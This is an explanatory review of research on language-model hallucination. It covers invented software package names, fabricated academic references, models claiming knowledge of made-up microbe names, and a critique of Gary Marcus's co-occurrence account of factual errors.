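Spracklen and others measured these errors in 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), they found that an average of 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and checked the package names against the live registries.

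| Model | Share of package mentions that were false | Share of responses with a false package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

The newer models did about as well as the better commercial models in the earlier study, and the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer far behind. GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst in one column and best in the other partly because it gave no usable code for 32% of the prompts.

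Other models still make far more of these errors. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of about 25% for Python across eight models, some of them very small. Giving the models retrieved information reduced the rate to about 12%.

Even for packages, which are easy to check, the measured rate of false names depends on what counts as false. Churilov's earlier estimates were higher, partly because they counted some correct code as wrong. In Python, a package can have one name in code and another for installation. Programs refer to the image library Pillow as "PIL", for example. When Churilov excluded such names and used the live registries instead of old lists, every model's rate fell by about a fifth.

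### What models build invented names from

All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names. Even two models would rarely invent the same name if they put names together more or less at random. The 104 names made up less than 5% of the 2,282 different false names in the study, but about 42% of all mentions of false names. More than half of the 104 were one character away from the name of a registered package.

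Churilov suggests that models learned some of these names from tutorials and posts that refer to packages informally. The models may also have applied a naming convention too widely. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found a similar pattern in models that run on a programmer's own computer. Half of the names they counted as hallucinations belonged to registered packages, which were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Examples include "pil" and "faiss", which are also everyday names for popular tools. In these cases, the model may have produced a familiar name where a slightly different one was needed, so rarity is an unlikely explanation.

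Invented references are more varied. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 of them in 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and classified 66 mainly as total fabrications, in which every detail was invented. Some references also included a valid identifier from a different paper.

Other references combine real names incorrectly. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 hallucinated references in research on computing education. One had a real title and venue, but every author was wrong. Another credited a real paper to prominent researchers in the field who hadn't written it. *CiteAudit* (2026) describes subtler changes to titles, such as replacing a technical term with a related one or rewording the whole title.

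Zhao and colleagues looked at the authors credited with titles that don't exist. These authors were 22% less likely to match an actual researcher than authors in real references were, so models often invent the people along with the paper. When there was a match, the researcher tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors in comparable real references. Zhao and colleagues accepted a match only if the researcher's earlier work was close to the subject of the citing paper, which makes it less likely that an invented common name matched a prolific researcher by chance. The pattern resembles the way well-known facts override rare ones in other experiments.

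The proportions of these errors are uncertain, because some are easier to find than others. Zhao and colleagues searched for missing titles, so their method would not count a real title with the wrong authors.

The two kinds of false reference probably have different causes. When a model gives a real paper the wrong authors, it has linked two names incorrectly, although it may produce each name correctly. It can make the same mistake with a person and a birthplace. A wholly invented title fits the first view better, but titles aren't entirely arbitrary labels. They describe their subject in a fairly predictable style, which helps a model write a convincing title for a paper that doesn't exist.

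### How believable an invented name is

Questions put to a model can also contain invented names. In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues made up 200 microbe names, in four sets of 50 ranging from obviously fake to scientifically plausible.

| How the researchers made the name | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Blue Apple |
| Two Latin words | Corpus magnum |
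| Real genus and invented species | Escherichia phantasmus |
| Invented genus and real species | Pseudobacterium coli |

Fifty-seven models were asked to label their knowledge of each microbe as limited, intermediate or extensive. Two of the three versions of the question also let them answer that they had no information.

The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of their answers, while the weakest did so in about 65%. When the researchers also counted claims of limited knowledge, the range ran from about 0.5% to 92%.

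The second range is harder to interpret. One version of the question didn't offer "no information" as an answer, so a cautious model might choose "limited" instead. "Limited" can also be a fair description, since someone who has never heard of *Escherichia phantasmus* can infer from its genus that it would be related to *E. coli*.

These totals combine all four sets, so they don't show whether believable names mislead models more often. Comparing the sets would help test the effect of shared parts. If models rated their knowledge of Escherichia phantasmus higher than their knowledge of Corpus magnum, the familiar genus would be the likely reason. The experiment also measures only these ratings, and a model might decline to describe a microbe after choosing "extensive" or invent several details about it after choosing "limited".

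### Patterns of words or records of individuals

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argues in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* that models make errors about people because they learn which words tend to appear together and don't have "a database of records" about individuals.

Marcus's main example is a false biography of the American actor Harry Shearer, which he attributes to Google's AI Overviews. The biography described Shearer as British and gave the name of his character in *This Is Spinal Tap* as David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls. Marcus points out that many entertainers are British, so the word "British" often appears near words for entertainers. A model that associates Shearer with other entertainers may therefore call him British.

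This is a plausible account of some errors, such as when a model connects Barack Obama's birth with Chicago or chooses Einstein when the question has ruled him out. Marcus also observes that models reproduce the structure of academic references while making up titles and journals, much as the studies of false references found. The Shearer biography is weaker evidence about a model's memory, because AI Overviews draws on web pages and may have misread or combined them.

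But experiments inside models show that models can link facts to particular names. Models use different vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state. When Che and Li replaced the vector for a video game's rare abbreviation with the one for its usual name, the model recovered nearly all the accuracy it had lost with the abbreviation. The rest of the question stayed the same, so the name's vector must have supplied information the model needed about that game. General associations between words such as "game" and "genre" couldn't have caused the improvement.

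One could still call this a pattern of co-occurrence, since the model learned it by predicting words. Marcus's claim is hard to test in that broad sense, because almost anything a model learns from text would count. The narrower claim, that models learn only which kinds of words go together, doesn't fit the evidence.

Marcus's claim that models lack a database is better supported. A database can usually find the same record by a person's name or a film's title, but a language model may recall a fact in only one direction, or under only one of a person's names. A model can also write a biography of a person who doesn't exist, whereas a database search for that person would return nothing.
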